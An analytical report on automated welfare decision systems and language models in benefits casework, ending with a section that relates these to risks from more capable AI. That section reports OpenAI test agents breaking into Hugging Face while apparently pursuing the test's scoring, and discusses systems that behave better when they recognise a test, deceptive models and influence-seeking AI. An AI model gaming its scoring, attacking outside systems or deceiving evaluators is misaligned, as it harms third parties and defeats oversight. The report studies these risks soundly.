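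In the Dutch childcare scandal, a learned model helped determine which parents came under suspicion, and its use of nationality exposed some to more scrutiny than others. If officials would never otherwise have reviewed a parent, AI was a cause of the harm to her. The size of her debt, however, came from the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The discrimination also didn't require AI, because an official could have put nationality into a hand-written risk profile.

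Amsterdam's Smart Check is the clearest case of a learned model causing harm. It wrongly flagged some applicants whom caseworkers would probably not have investigated, and its selections were biased in a way its developers had not predicted. It did far less harm than the other three systems because a flag led only to an investigation, and because the city measured the results and stopped using it.

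## Language models in benefits casework

Much of a benefits file is prose, such as letters, interview notes and hearing transcripts, which a language model can process directly. Agencies have therefore started using these models to answer claimants' questions, summarise files and draft decisions. Officials and vendors often announce a system long before any caseworker relies on it, so it helps to check the source and date of any statement about its use.

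### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's unemployment agency, DETR, had more than 40,000 appeals waiting when Christopher Sewell took it over in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The agency began working with Google that September, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). In August 2024, state officials approved a $1 million contract for a tool that would read hearing transcripts and draft rulings. American City and County's *Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (2024) reported that the tool might take five minutes to do work that takes an employee up to three hours.

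Nevada DETR soon claimed in *Transforming Public Service* (2025), its entry for a technology award, that it had cut turnaround times by up to 75% and was consistently beating federal timeliness benchmarks. It attributed those benchmarks to the Department of Justice, although the Department of Labor oversees unemployment insurance.

In March 2026, however, the launch was still weeks away. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed it. The agency had spent about $1.1 million of the $2.6 million it now expected the project to cost. Sewell said that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking "a lot longer than we thought". The 75% figure probably came from tests, since the agency was not yet using the tool for live appeals.

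The Google tool was in use by September 2026, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). Nobody had reviewed how often it failed or how often staff accepted its mistakes. Edgar Flores, who chairs a legislative committee, said that people appealing benefit denials had tried and failed to reach a person, but he did not establish that the tool was to blame. Lawmakers plan to take up an oversight bill in the session starting in February 2027.

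Most of the backlog disappeared without the tool. Sewell put the backlog at under 5,000 cases in 2024, well before the launch. The remaining argument for the tool is speed, and the agency's own numbers on that are mixed. Officials say the tool takes five minutes to draft a ruling and a person's review can add 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, a referee, the official who hears the appeal, takes between 10 minutes and several hours. The simplest appeals may therefore take longer with the tool. A three-hour case could take 35 minutes, but only if the referee can check the draft without going through all the evidence again.

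### Other systems in use

Novatio Solutions' press release *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026) announced a system, built on Google's Gemini model, that asks claimants about their case and gives the adjudicator a summary and a timeline. Novatio calls the project "a landmark example", but the Utah official quoted in the release says only that it could reduce follow-up calls to claimants.

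| System | What it does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada unemployment appeals | Drafts rulings for a referee to sign | In use by September 2026, with no published review of errors |
| Utah unemployment claims | Questions claimants and summarises cases | Deployed by March 2026, according to the vendor |
| Michigan unemployment agency | Answers claimants' questions through a chatbot | In use since July 2025 |
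| Michigan food aid | Reads case documents | In use in 2026 |

In Australia, the parliamentary inquiry into AI cited a 2024 report that found limited use of generative AI by the New South Wales government but considerable interest in it. The federal agency Services Australia says it doesn't use AI to process claims. Agencies' own statements provide little further detail. Those that Pan and colleagues collected have a median length of 498 words, about a ninth the length of a typical app's privacy policy.

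### One appeal, from hearing to signature

Suppose the café tells the agency that Ruth quit, the agency refuses her benefit, and she appeals. She has a letter showing that the café closed. In a system like Nevada's, her hearing is on Zoom. Software transcribes it, and the model receives the transcript and both sides' documents.

Errors can occur before the model writes anything. The transcript might record "I didn't quit" as "I did quit", or the café's letter might never reach the model. When Nevada tested its tool on old appeals, the tool did not gather information from all the documents. Sewell says the agency has fixed this. In Michigan, MiDAS similarly couldn't read answers that claimants had faxed.

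Next, Nevada's system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a database of state unemployment law and earlier appeals, and adds what it finds to the model's input. A common way to search is to divide the documents into short passages, convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and select the passages whose numbers are closest to those for the question.

A language model can base its answer on a passage that is related to the question but doesn't answer it. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published by the Digital Government Hub in March 2025, describes an example from tests by researchers at Georgetown University. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 495-page Georgia manual for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, and asked who was eligible. The model listed an age between 53 and 59, residence with a child and voluntary enrolment in a work programme. It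 had apparently found the criteria for one small group and presented them as the test for everybody.

Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong law in testing, a problem Sewell says is also fixed. Outdated law is harder for a reviewer to notice because it looks familiar and used to be right. Any wrong decisions in a database of earlier appeals can also serve as models for new ones.

The model then summarises the evidence. It may invent a fact, for example that Ruth handed in her notice on 3 May. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact, so a court might be unable to overturn a decision based on an invented fact. The summary may also omit the closure letter, which is harder to catch because a referee who reads only the summary has no sign that anything is missing.

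The next step is a proposed finding, which should depend on what happened to Ruth and not on how she describes it. But "I left when they shut" could lead to a different result from "they let me go". The Georgetown researchers found that GPT-4o's output was highly sensitive to phrasing when they asked it to extract rules from policy documents. An agency can test for this by rewording old appeals without changing the facts and counting how often the outcome changes.

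The model also writes reasons, which can read well without describing how it reached its finding, so a court might examine an argument that played no part in the result. Matthew Dahl, who studies legal AI at Yale, told Gizmodo that officials may be unable to work out where an error began, because it is hard to preserve a model's decision-making at a given moment for later questioning. The agency can at least check whether the stated reasons would justify the result under the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) combines AI with formal logic and draws on California's food-assistance rules. Such a check would catch a draft that cites the right rule and then misapplies it, but not one based on an invented fact.

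Finally, the referee reviews the draft and signs it if she agrees. If she disagrees, she revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. Investigating is a good way to find faults, but it makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing, as CSG's proposed design for Michigan would have done. Nevada could reduce the pressure to agree by also investigating a random sample of the drafts that referees accept.

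Ruth would be the best person to spot a missing letter. But *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, objects that claimants might not even know the tool is involved, and Nevada doesn't ask for their consent. If the agency sent Ruth the summary of the evidence before the referee signed, she could correct it while that was still easy.

### Scores on benefit questions

*Public Benefits Bench* (Vals AI, 2026) tested language models on 459 SNAP scenarios, using marking guides that policy experts had checked. As of the 9 June 2026 update, the best model was Claude Fable 5, which answered 71.7% correctly. Vals AI concluded that no general-purpose model could be trusted with guidance on SNAP.

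The company tested each model alone, with web search, with the chance to hold a conversation, and with both. Vals AI gives these results for three of the models:

| Help given to the model | Claude Opus 4.8 | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 36.6% | 26.9% | 31.5% |
| Web search | 40.6% | 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Conversation | 60.9% | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| Both | 68.1% | 64.1% | 62.9% |

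Conversation helped all three models far more than search did. For Claude Opus 4.8, conversation added 24 points and search added 4. This is probably because people leave out important facts, such as their state or who lives with them, and a model can find these out by asking. An agency tool that only reads a finished file, without asking the claimant questions, lacks the feature that helped most.

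Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models, so the 71.7% score dates from June 2026 and newer models may do better. The test also measures advice to the public. A caseworker usually has verified facts and her own knowledge of the rules, so the same model could be more accurate inside an agency, or its errors less harmful.

In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino tested about 45 models on whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can be eligible for SNAP. The answer depends partly on the state. Pennsylvania, for example, has no limit on savings for many households. Newer models did much better than older ones. One question can't measure accuracy across a whole programme, but the improvement is a good reason not to judge current models by tests from 2024.

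That caution applies to Georgetown's scores, since the researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the kind of error they found is still useful to know. When they gave GPT-4o the official manuals and asked 19 questions about each of 12 state programmes, its answers were mostly accurate but incomplete. On a five-point scale, average accuracy for SNAP ranged from 4.2 to 4.8 across the states, and average completeness from 1.7 to 3.2. No answer about SNAP in Michigan scored a 4 or 5 for completeness. The two scorers knew the documents but were not experts in the states' policies.

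An incomplete answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. If an answer states four conditions for a benefit correctly but omits the exception for people with disabilities, a disabled reader will wrongly conclude that she doesn't qualify. The researchers also noticed that the chatbots sounded as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Models that write the rules

An agency could avoid some of these problems by using a language model once, to turn the law into code, and then running the code. Ruth's claim would go through an ordinary rule engine, and lawyers could examine each rule before it affected anyone.

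Digital Government Hub summarises two Georgetown experiments on this idea. In the first, GPT-4o filled in a template with each state's eligibility rules. Without the policy manuals, it got none of the income and asset limits right, but all of the citizenship and work requirements were correct. Those requirements are more alike across states, while the limits are specific numbers that differ by state and change over time. Giving the model the manuals largely solved the problem. The template also helped, because asking the model directly to find the rules had produced unreliable results.

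In the second experiment, the researchers tried three ways of getting GPT-4o to write an eligibility program.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A policy excerpt and a simple request | The program ran but was unstable and gave incorrect output |
| The excerpt and detailed instructions, which addressed the first program's faults | The program ran better and its output was partly correct |
| A chain of steps, from excerpt to summary to outline to code | The program did not run |

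A condition lost in the chain's summary can't reappear in the code, and each later step can add its own mistakes, even though the chain seems the most careful method. The detailed instructions worked best because people who had studied the first failure wrote them, which took the kind of expert labour that automation is supposed to save.

Current models write much better code than GPT-4o, so the experiment is worth repeating despite these scores. The legal difficulties would remain, because teams of programmers and lawyers interpreted the same statute differently, and a model also has to choose an interpretation. An agency could have several models encode the law separately and send their disagreements to a lawyer, although models trained on similar text may misread it in the same way.

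### Invented sources in an assurance report

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a review to the Australian government of the computer system that applies automatic penalties to jobseekers. The Associated Press reported in October that the review, which cost 440,000 Australian dollars, cited nonexistent academic work and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, drew attention to the errors after he saw a colleague credited with a book that Rudge had never heard of. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said that the recommendations had not changed.

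The government had paid Deloitte to assess whether a system could be trusted. Checking that a book exists takes a minute and requires no judgement. Deloitte had a large fee and none of the time pressure of a benefits office, yet neither its staff nor the department caught the faulty references.

Invented references do not prove that the review's findings were wrong, and one report can't show how common the problem is. But the example gives reason to doubt that a referee would find subtler errors in a few minutes. The report was public and a specialist happened to read it, but Ruth's ruling would go to her and her former employer, and neither is likely to know whether the cases in it are real.

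### Reviewing 10,000 drafts a week

Suppose a large agency produces 10,000 draft decisions a week, and 3% of them, or 300, contain an error that changes what the claimant gets. If reviewers catch 60% of those, or 180, the other 120 wrong decisions go out every week, which is about 6,200 a year.

| Drafts that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Wrong decisions a week |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 60% | 120 |
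| 3% | 90% | 30 |
| 10% | 60% | 400 |
| 1% | 60% | 40 |
| 1% | 30% | 70 |

Nevada's contract required the state's workers to agree with nine in ten of the tool's decisions, and the third row uses the error rate this would tolerate. The state says it wants the actual rate to be somewhat lower. In the last row, reviewers have become less alert because only one draft in a hundred contains a mistake. Their reduced alertness cancels more than a third of the benefit of cutting the draft error rate from 3% to 1%.

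An average catch rate can also hide a serious failure. Suppose that 200 of the 300 errors are factual slips, such as a wrong date, and reviewers catch 85% of them. The other 100 come from one outdated provision, and reviewers catch only 10% of these because they rely on the tool for the law. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but 90 of the 120 remaining wrong decisions affect people in the same legal position, and more careful proofreading would do little to help them.

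Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly change 1% of the 9,700 sound drafts, they add 97 errors, bringing the total to 217. Review takes about 42 full-time staff at 10 minutes a draft, or 125 at 30 minutes.

None of this shows that the agency should go back to writing every decision by hand. If its caseworkers got 5% of cases wrong on their own, they would make 500 wrong decisions a week, so even 217 would be a large improvement. Amy Perez, a former official who worked on modernising unemployment insurance, told Gizmodo that governments should use such tools only after establishing that the tools are at least as good as a person.

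To find out, the agency needs experts to decide a random sample of cases from scratch, without seeing the drafts. At 120 errors per 10,000 decisions, a sample of 100 cases a week would contain about 16 errors over a quarter. That is enough to notice an outdated provision, but only enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.

### Comparison with rule engines

Unlike a rule engine, a language model may treat two identical claims differently. Even when its settings make it give the same answer to the same text, a small change in wording can alter the result. Two waiters who lost their jobs on the same day could get different decisions because one writes better. Castlepoint Systems, a software company, told the Australian parliamentary inquiry that language models have no place in decisions where a mistake could harm someone, because people cannot trace how the model reached its result.

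A language model can be inconsistent and still repeat the same error across many claims. If it misinterprets how the law treats seasonal work, it may refuse most seasonal workers but approve a few, and give differently worded reasons for the refusals. Michigan could search its records for every fraud finding that rested on a missing reply, but a search through thousands of individually worded rulings is much more likely to miss some of the people affected.

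Language models have an advantage over rule engines in handling unforeseen exceptions. Suppose Ruth was a day late with her appeal because the café's owner had asked her to stay and deal with a flood. No programmer would have written a condition for that, so a rule engine would reject the appeal. A model could flag the flood to the referee as possible good cause. But models can fail on exceptions that the law states precisely. The Georgetown researchers warn about linked conditions, such as an income limit that changes if someone in the household is elderly or disabled.

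The most neglected difference between rule engines and language models is who controls updates. A rule engine keeps its rules until the agency changes them. A language model often runs on its vendor's computers, and the vendor can replace it with a version that scores better overall but handles some appeals worse, so an agency's accuracy test applies only to the version it tested. The Georgetown researchers note that their own prompts may produce different answers when rerun, because vendors keep updating the models.

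Nevada planned to have a committee monitor its tool weekly during development and quarterly after the launch. If an update went wrong just after a quarterly meeting, the committee might not discuss it for three months. A better safeguard would be a contract that lets the agency keep using one version until it has tested the next. Nevada could run those tests on the old appeals it used during development. The agency should also record which version it used to draft each ruling, so that it can find the people affected by a faulty version.

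These differences suggest dividing the work. A rule engine is better at calculating Ruth's benefit from agreed facts, and a language model is better at finding the closure letter among 80 pages. Someone still has to decide whether the letter proves that she lost her job through no fault of her own.

### Where the models could help

Delays in benefits decisions do serious harm. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites 2017 figures showing that injured veterans in the United States waited an average of five to seven years for their disability appeals, and that an estimated 7% died while waiting. Human decisions are also often wrong. The paper cites estimates that 20% to 40% of decisions in the federal workers' compensation system contain errors and that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. A tool that drafts accurately could therefore help many people, and it would be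 a mistake to reject it because it sometimes fails.

Rewriting notices in plain language carries much less risk than drafting rulings, because an official can compare the new text with the old. That comparison still matters, since a simpler notice that omits an appeal deadline is worse than the clumsy original. Pan and colleagues found that the typical Australian statement about AI requires a college-level reader, and that none of the 101 statements met the government's own standard for simple words. They scored the statements with GPT-5, which largely agreed with a human expert on a sample of ten. An agency could screen its letters in the same way.

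Claimants can use the models too. In *Can AI agents help people apply for SNAP*, staff at the benefits company Propel describe asking ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to fill in online SNAP applications in two states, without submitting any. This help could matter most to people who give up on long forms. But wrong advice can cost them money, because someone wrongly told that her savings disqualify her may never apply, which leaves the agency with no decision to correct.

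Perhaps the most promising use of language models is to find the agency's own mistakes. American states now have a strong financial reason to reduce these. According to CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, each state's payment error rate in 2025 and 2026 will determine its share of the cost of food benefits when a new law first takes effect. Most errors are unintentional, and both staff and households make them. A model could compare the documents in a file with the proposed payment and flag possible errors, such as rent that nobody deducted, for a caseworker to check. A false alert would take only a few minutes of her time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to reduce payment errors, so it can't show how caseworkers would respond to the alerts.

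The financial incentive doesn't extend to wrongful denials, because the payment error rate covers only households that received too much or too little. If 44% of denials are incorrect, they may be the files most worth checking, but a state that buys a tool only to lower its error rate has no reason to run it on them. Federal officials could require states to check a random sample of denials with the tool and reopen any that a caseworker finds to be wrong.

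## What these failures show about more capable AI

Welfare scandals sometimes turn up as evidence in arguments about much more advanced systems. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite Robodebt in a paper about AI agents, which are systems that choose and take actions without a person approving each one. The general argument from past failures has three premises and a conclusion:

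1. Public institutions have handed decisions to systems they had not properly checked.
2. The incentives that led them to do so still exist.
3. As systems become more capable, institutions will hand them more decisions.
4. Similar harms will therefore recur, and some may be larger.

The first two premises are mostly true. The third is less certain, and the conclusion follows only in a modest form.

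### Testing the premises

Some agencies never checked their systems, and others checked but ignored the results. Australia's welfare department tested income averaging in 2014, found that nearly all the resulting debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated, and went ahead. A check can also be badly designed. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it could identify cases that doctors were already treating.

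In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that debates about AI ethics often overlook whether a system works at all. By that argument, making Robodebt's averaging fairer or easier to explain would not have fixed it, because averaging could not reliably show whether someone owed a debt. The argument is less useful for a system that works well but serves a bad policy.

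The incentives in the second premise, savings and penalty income, have weakened a little. Australia refunded what it had collected through averaging and agreed to pay another $587 million in two settlements. But the officials who promised the savings did not have to fund the settlements, which came six and eleven years after the scheme began. Michigan refunded about $21 million and later paid a $20 million settlement. Michigan's payments total about a quarter of the $155 million that its penalty fund had reached by late 2016, although some of that fund came from valid penalties.

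Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt the third premise. They expect AI to spread through high-stakes work over decades. They and their colleagues compiled about 50 examples of machine learning being used to make decisions about people by predicting their future, and most relied on regression or other old, simple techniques. Nevada's experience fits this view, since its appeals tool was still not in live use two and a half years after the agency began working with Google.

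Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. Robodebt and MiDAS, which they do not discuss, count against this claim, because both agencies gave their software consequential decisions without any such proof. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business, and regulators to step in where the harm from companies' accidents falls on others. But a benefits agency has no competitors, and its mistakes mostly harm claimants. Narayanan and Kapoor do recognise that governments can move too fast, and mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

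*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for its popularity isn't evidence about how quickly agencies will adopt AI.

An agency's decision to delegate work to a system also depends less on the system's capability than the third premise implies. Robodebt's formula calculated debts much less accurately than the staff it replaced, but the department used it in hundreds of thousands of cases because it was cheap. Greater capability lets agencies delegate more kinds of work, including reading letters, judging excuses and deciding appeals.

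Governments can also reverse delegation to automated systems. Michigan ended automatic fraud findings, Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model and Sweden withdrew one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of a gradual loss of human control for assuming "uninterrupted technological progress". Several of the welfare systems stopped after people objected, which is a reason to take that criticism seriously.

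Similar harms have already recurred. In 2025, ten years after Robodebt began, Britain's tax authority suspended child benefit because of faulty travel records. Whether future harms will be larger depends on how many errors the new systems make and what powers agencies give them.

A stronger conclusion would be that people will lose control of their institutions. The welfare cases offer little direct support for this, because people could still stop the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the risk is above zero. They worry more about harms such as entrenched discrimination and concentrated power. They expect these to come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, which is close to what happened in Robodebt.

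### Getting what an agency can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes one route to the ambitious conclusion. Machine learning is good at goals that are easy to measure over short periods, because a developer can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work. It is easier to reduce reported crime this way than to prevent crime. Institutions will therefore give AI systems measurable substitutes for their real goals, and as the systems get better at pursuing the substitutes, the substitutes will diverge from those goals. A police force that aims for fewer complaints may suppress complaints and hide its failures. For a while people can fix this by choosing better measures. Eventually that work becomes too complex for people, who hand it to machines that pursue some measurable goal of their own.

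Christiano cites no welfare case, so the comparison is an inference, but the resemblance is close. In Michigan's accounts, a false fraud finding looked the same as a correct one. Australia's welfare department kept its tribunal losses out of public view. Officials did this without machine learning, which is consistent with Christiano's view that AI will amplify a tendency institutions already have.

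A more capable system could find such strategies by itself. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 people notices for debts they don't owe, and has software test two versions of the notice. The first version leads to 200 appeals. The second, which is friendlier and mentions the right of appeal further down, leads to 80. If the software is set to minimize disputes, it will choose the second. The agency's annual report will show a 60% fall in disputes, although the debts are just as false and nobody intended to mislead anyone.

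The most important question is whether people can still check the measure against something independent. In Robodebt they could, because payslips showed what people had earned. Christiano imagines a world where there may be no clear point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. A benefits agency would come close to that if the same system wrote the letters, answered the phones, surveyed claimants and reported the results.

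The second half of Christiano's scenario is less like the welfare cases. In it, training might produce systems that seek influence, because being useful and looking harmless would help them gain influence and also score well in training. If many such systems failed together, people might be unable to recover, or leaders might find that an automated bureaucracy no longer followed their orders. Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce such systems. Robodebt isn't evidence that it would, because an averaging formula has no aims and officials kept it running.

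### When the state needs fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI could make governments less answerable to their citizens even if no AI system seeks power. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. The same could happen to other governments if AI produced most of the taxable wealth and did most of the administration.

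Officials are part of this mechanism because they use judgement when they apply the law and can question or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems that people successfully control would not challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to a government that wants more control.

Their discussion of states cites no welfare scandal, but MiDAS is a small example of their point about officials. A consultancy had complained that Michigan's staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. This reluctance was a check on the agency that no statute had created, and the software removed it. Staff also helped end the automatic findings by telling the director that the system was finding fraud too often.

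Robodebt fits less well with Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that a state's dependence on its people may matter more than elections and other formal controls. The Australian government depended on its citizens for votes and taxes throughout the scheme, but this didn't protect welfare recipients. An official refused to support the proposal in 2014, and it went ahead anyway. The scheme was stopped by court action, which is a formal control.

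A bigger difference from these scandals is that public services might work very well in the milder version of gradual disempowerment, with less corruption and lower costs, while citizens slowly lose any real influence over them. Robodebt became a scandal because it produced false debts that people could disprove. A system that made few mistakes would not cause this kind of scandal, even if nobody could influence it, so past scandals are a poor guide to how likely such a system is.

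Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in legal processes. A benefits agency could publish the share of disputed decisions in which a person with the power to change the result had examined the evidence. The agency would need to define this measure strictly, because Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more burdensome a limit on AI is, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and Michigan's files show that "staff involvement" can mean very little.

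### How each fault changes with capability

The faults in the welfare cases do not all respond to greater capability in the same way.

| Fault | Effect of greater capability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Probably worsens | Systems make fewer mistakes per decision, but agencies can automate far more decisions and may share one model |
| Secrecy | Unchanged | Officials can withhold legal advice and test results whatever software they use |
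| Inscrutability | Worsens, with some relief | People find the reasoning harder to follow, although AI tools may help them examine it |
| Proxy targets | Changes in kind | A rule applies a bad measure as written, while a system that optimises looks for new ways to improve the number |
| Missing recourse | Could ease or worsen | Claimants get help with appeals, but agencies may automate the appeals and lose the staff who could take over |

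Whether automating at a larger scale causes more mistakes depends on how much accuracy improves. Robodebt's online system made compliance interventions about 50 times as frequent, at least for a time. To make no more mistakes than before, the department would have had to cut an error rate of 5%, for example, to about 0.1%. A capable system might be that accurate at arithmetic, but reaching the same accuracy on disputed questions of fact would be much harder.

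Sharing a model adds to the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them. An ordinary error in interpreting the law would spread the same way. Robodebt's formula affected one department's payments, but if the unemployment, housing and disability agencies all used one language model, it could apply the same wrong definition of "household" in all three.

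Separate systems can also cause harm when they interact, even if each works as intended. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores this with two invented scenarios, one about implicit social scoring in social welfare. A simpler example shows how such scoring could start. The unemployment agency's system marks Ruth's file "under review" because of her café wages. The housing agency's system reads the mark and delays her rent subsidy, and a training provider's system then gives her place to someone with a more stable address. Nobody decided to penalise people under review, and no single agency could find the whole problem in its own records.

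Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI decisions may be so hard to understand that reviewing them requires more AI. The worry is reasonable if both systems share the same blind spots. It matters less where a reviewer can check the result against a payslip without knowing how the system reached it.

The same technology could make appeals much easier. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 people with a false debt now appeal, and 500 do so once a language model can write the letter. Many more people would get their money back. But an agency with about six times as many appeals would be tempted to have a model decide those too. If it used the model that made the original decisions, most of the mistakes would go uncorrected.

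Large-scale delegation can also be hard to reverse. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano argued that people who have delegated enough work to AI systems may have no alternative to using them, and that the systems could also stop people from taking the work back. People can lose their alternatives even if the systems do nothing to stop them. Michigan could have its staff make fraud findings again in 2015 because it still employed people who knew how. An agency that had dismissed its caseworkers ten years earlier would have to keep using a system it knew was faulty, or stop paying benefits while it trained new caseworkers.

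### Obedient and disobedient failures

Robodebt did what the department told it to do, and the harm came from those instructions. This is an obedient failure, as opposed to a disobedient one, in which a system exceeds its instructions or authority. Narayanan and Kapoor define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user, and by that definition Robodebt was well aligned. A more capable but equally obedient system would have carried out the same policy more efficiently.

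None of the welfare scandals involved disobedience, but developers of AI agents now have to deal with it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that was not part of the test. In August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The test score was a proxy target, and MiDAS had one too, but it could not have attacked another organisation to meet it.

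Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. They argue that after several such incidents, anyone who deploys an agent should expect harm of this kind, so the unpredictability of a particular agent is no excuse. This is persuasive. Their larger argument is that agents need a new legal registry so that courts can tell who is responsible. Robodebt gives this little support, because everyone knew which department had sent the debt letters, and the Federal Court dealt with them under existing law, although it took years.

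Safeguards that work against one kind of failure may do little against the other.

| Safeguard | Obedient failure | Disobedient failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch | Effective if officials have to act on the results | Weaker if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| A person approves each decision | Weak if that person follows the same faulty instructions | Useful only if the person understands the action and has time to stop it |
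| Narrow powers for the system | Weak, because the agency can widen them | Strong, because the system cannot easily do what it has no access to |
| A system that refuses unlawful instructions | Potentially strong | Weak, and could make the system harder to control |

The row on tests is the most worrying. A rule engine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a more capable system might recognise a test and behave better during it. Christiano thinks testing whether a system seems trustworthy could favour systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining the inside of a model, using other AI systems to look for deception and adding several layers of defence. Both sides could be right at different levels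 of capability, and the welfare cases can't settle the matter because none of their systems could deceive anyone.

Unlike a rule engine, a language model could also argue with claimants, giving each one a different, plausible reason not to appeal. Robodebt's letters misled many people, but every recipient could show the same text to a lawyer or a journalist. With a language model, outsiders would need to read thousands of private conversations to see the pattern.

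Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every decision usually ends in rubber-stamping. They prefer methods such as audits, limited access and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when a measure of safety gets too bad. Suppose an agency has independent staff re-examine 20 automatic findings a week, and the system shuts down if three or more are wrong. About 85% of MiDAS's automatic findings were eventually reversed, so it would almost certainly have shut down in the first week. A system that got 3% wrong would trip the breaker only about once a year, even if it decided 10,000 cases a week and got 300 of them wrong. The breaker would therefore protect well against another MiDAS, but more capable systems will need larger samples. The breaker also has to work without an official's permission, since officials in both Michigan and Australia ignored plain warnings.

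#### Noticing an unlawful instruction

Unlike rule engines, capable AI systems can compare their instructions with the law. If Australia's welfare department had given a language model the Social Security Act, the policy manual and Owen's file, the model might have flagged that an annual total was not evidence of what he earned in any fortnight.

It is unclear how much that would have helped. Lawyers had already raised the same objection with officials, some of whom hid it. A model's objection would be just as easy to ignore if only the department could read it. Officials could also tell the model not to raise the subject, or buy one that never does.

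An objection would be harder to hide if the system had to record it in every affected file and send a copy to an ombudsman. With hundreds of thousands of files, the ombudsman could receive a huge number of identical reports, so they would need to be grouped by instruction. The system should only object and pause, not act on its own reading of the law. A system that changed payments whenever it disagreed with the manual would be disobeying its instructions, and it could make a new mistake in every file if it misread the Act.

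### What a sample of scandals can show

This argument uses only cases that somebody noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, and that the process by which incidents become news is selective and biased. Reporters rarely cover a benefit system that pays people the right amount year after year. The scandals can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often automation fails.

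Selection can also distort comparisons between types of system. Suppose governments use 800 rule engines and 200 learned models, and 5% of each fail badly. People find failures in rule engines more easily, because a lawyer can read a rule and show that its result is wrong.

| | Rule engines | Learned models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Systems in use | 800 | 200 |
| Serious failures | 40 | 10 |
| Failures that become public | 20 | 2 |
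| Apparent failure rate | 2.5% | 1% |

In the 22 public cases, rule engines look two and a half times as dangerous as learned models, although the two types fail equally often. Someone who saw only those cases might wrongly conclude that learned models are safe or that automation always fails. The selection of cases that become public could therefore make automation look worse overall than it is, while hiding the failures of more capable systems.

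Failure rates can't be calculated because the total number of systems, and of decisions they make, is unknown. The count of 64 Australian statutes that permit decisions by computer is little help, since a single statute can cover a whole benefits system, and algorithm registers are too incomplete to supply the totals. A list of cancelled systems would help a little, since it could include projects that ended quietly. But counting each cancellation as one failure would penalise governments for testing carefully. Amsterdam cancelled its model because careful testing revealed a problem, while Michigan stopped its automatic findings after they had harmed tens of thousands of people.

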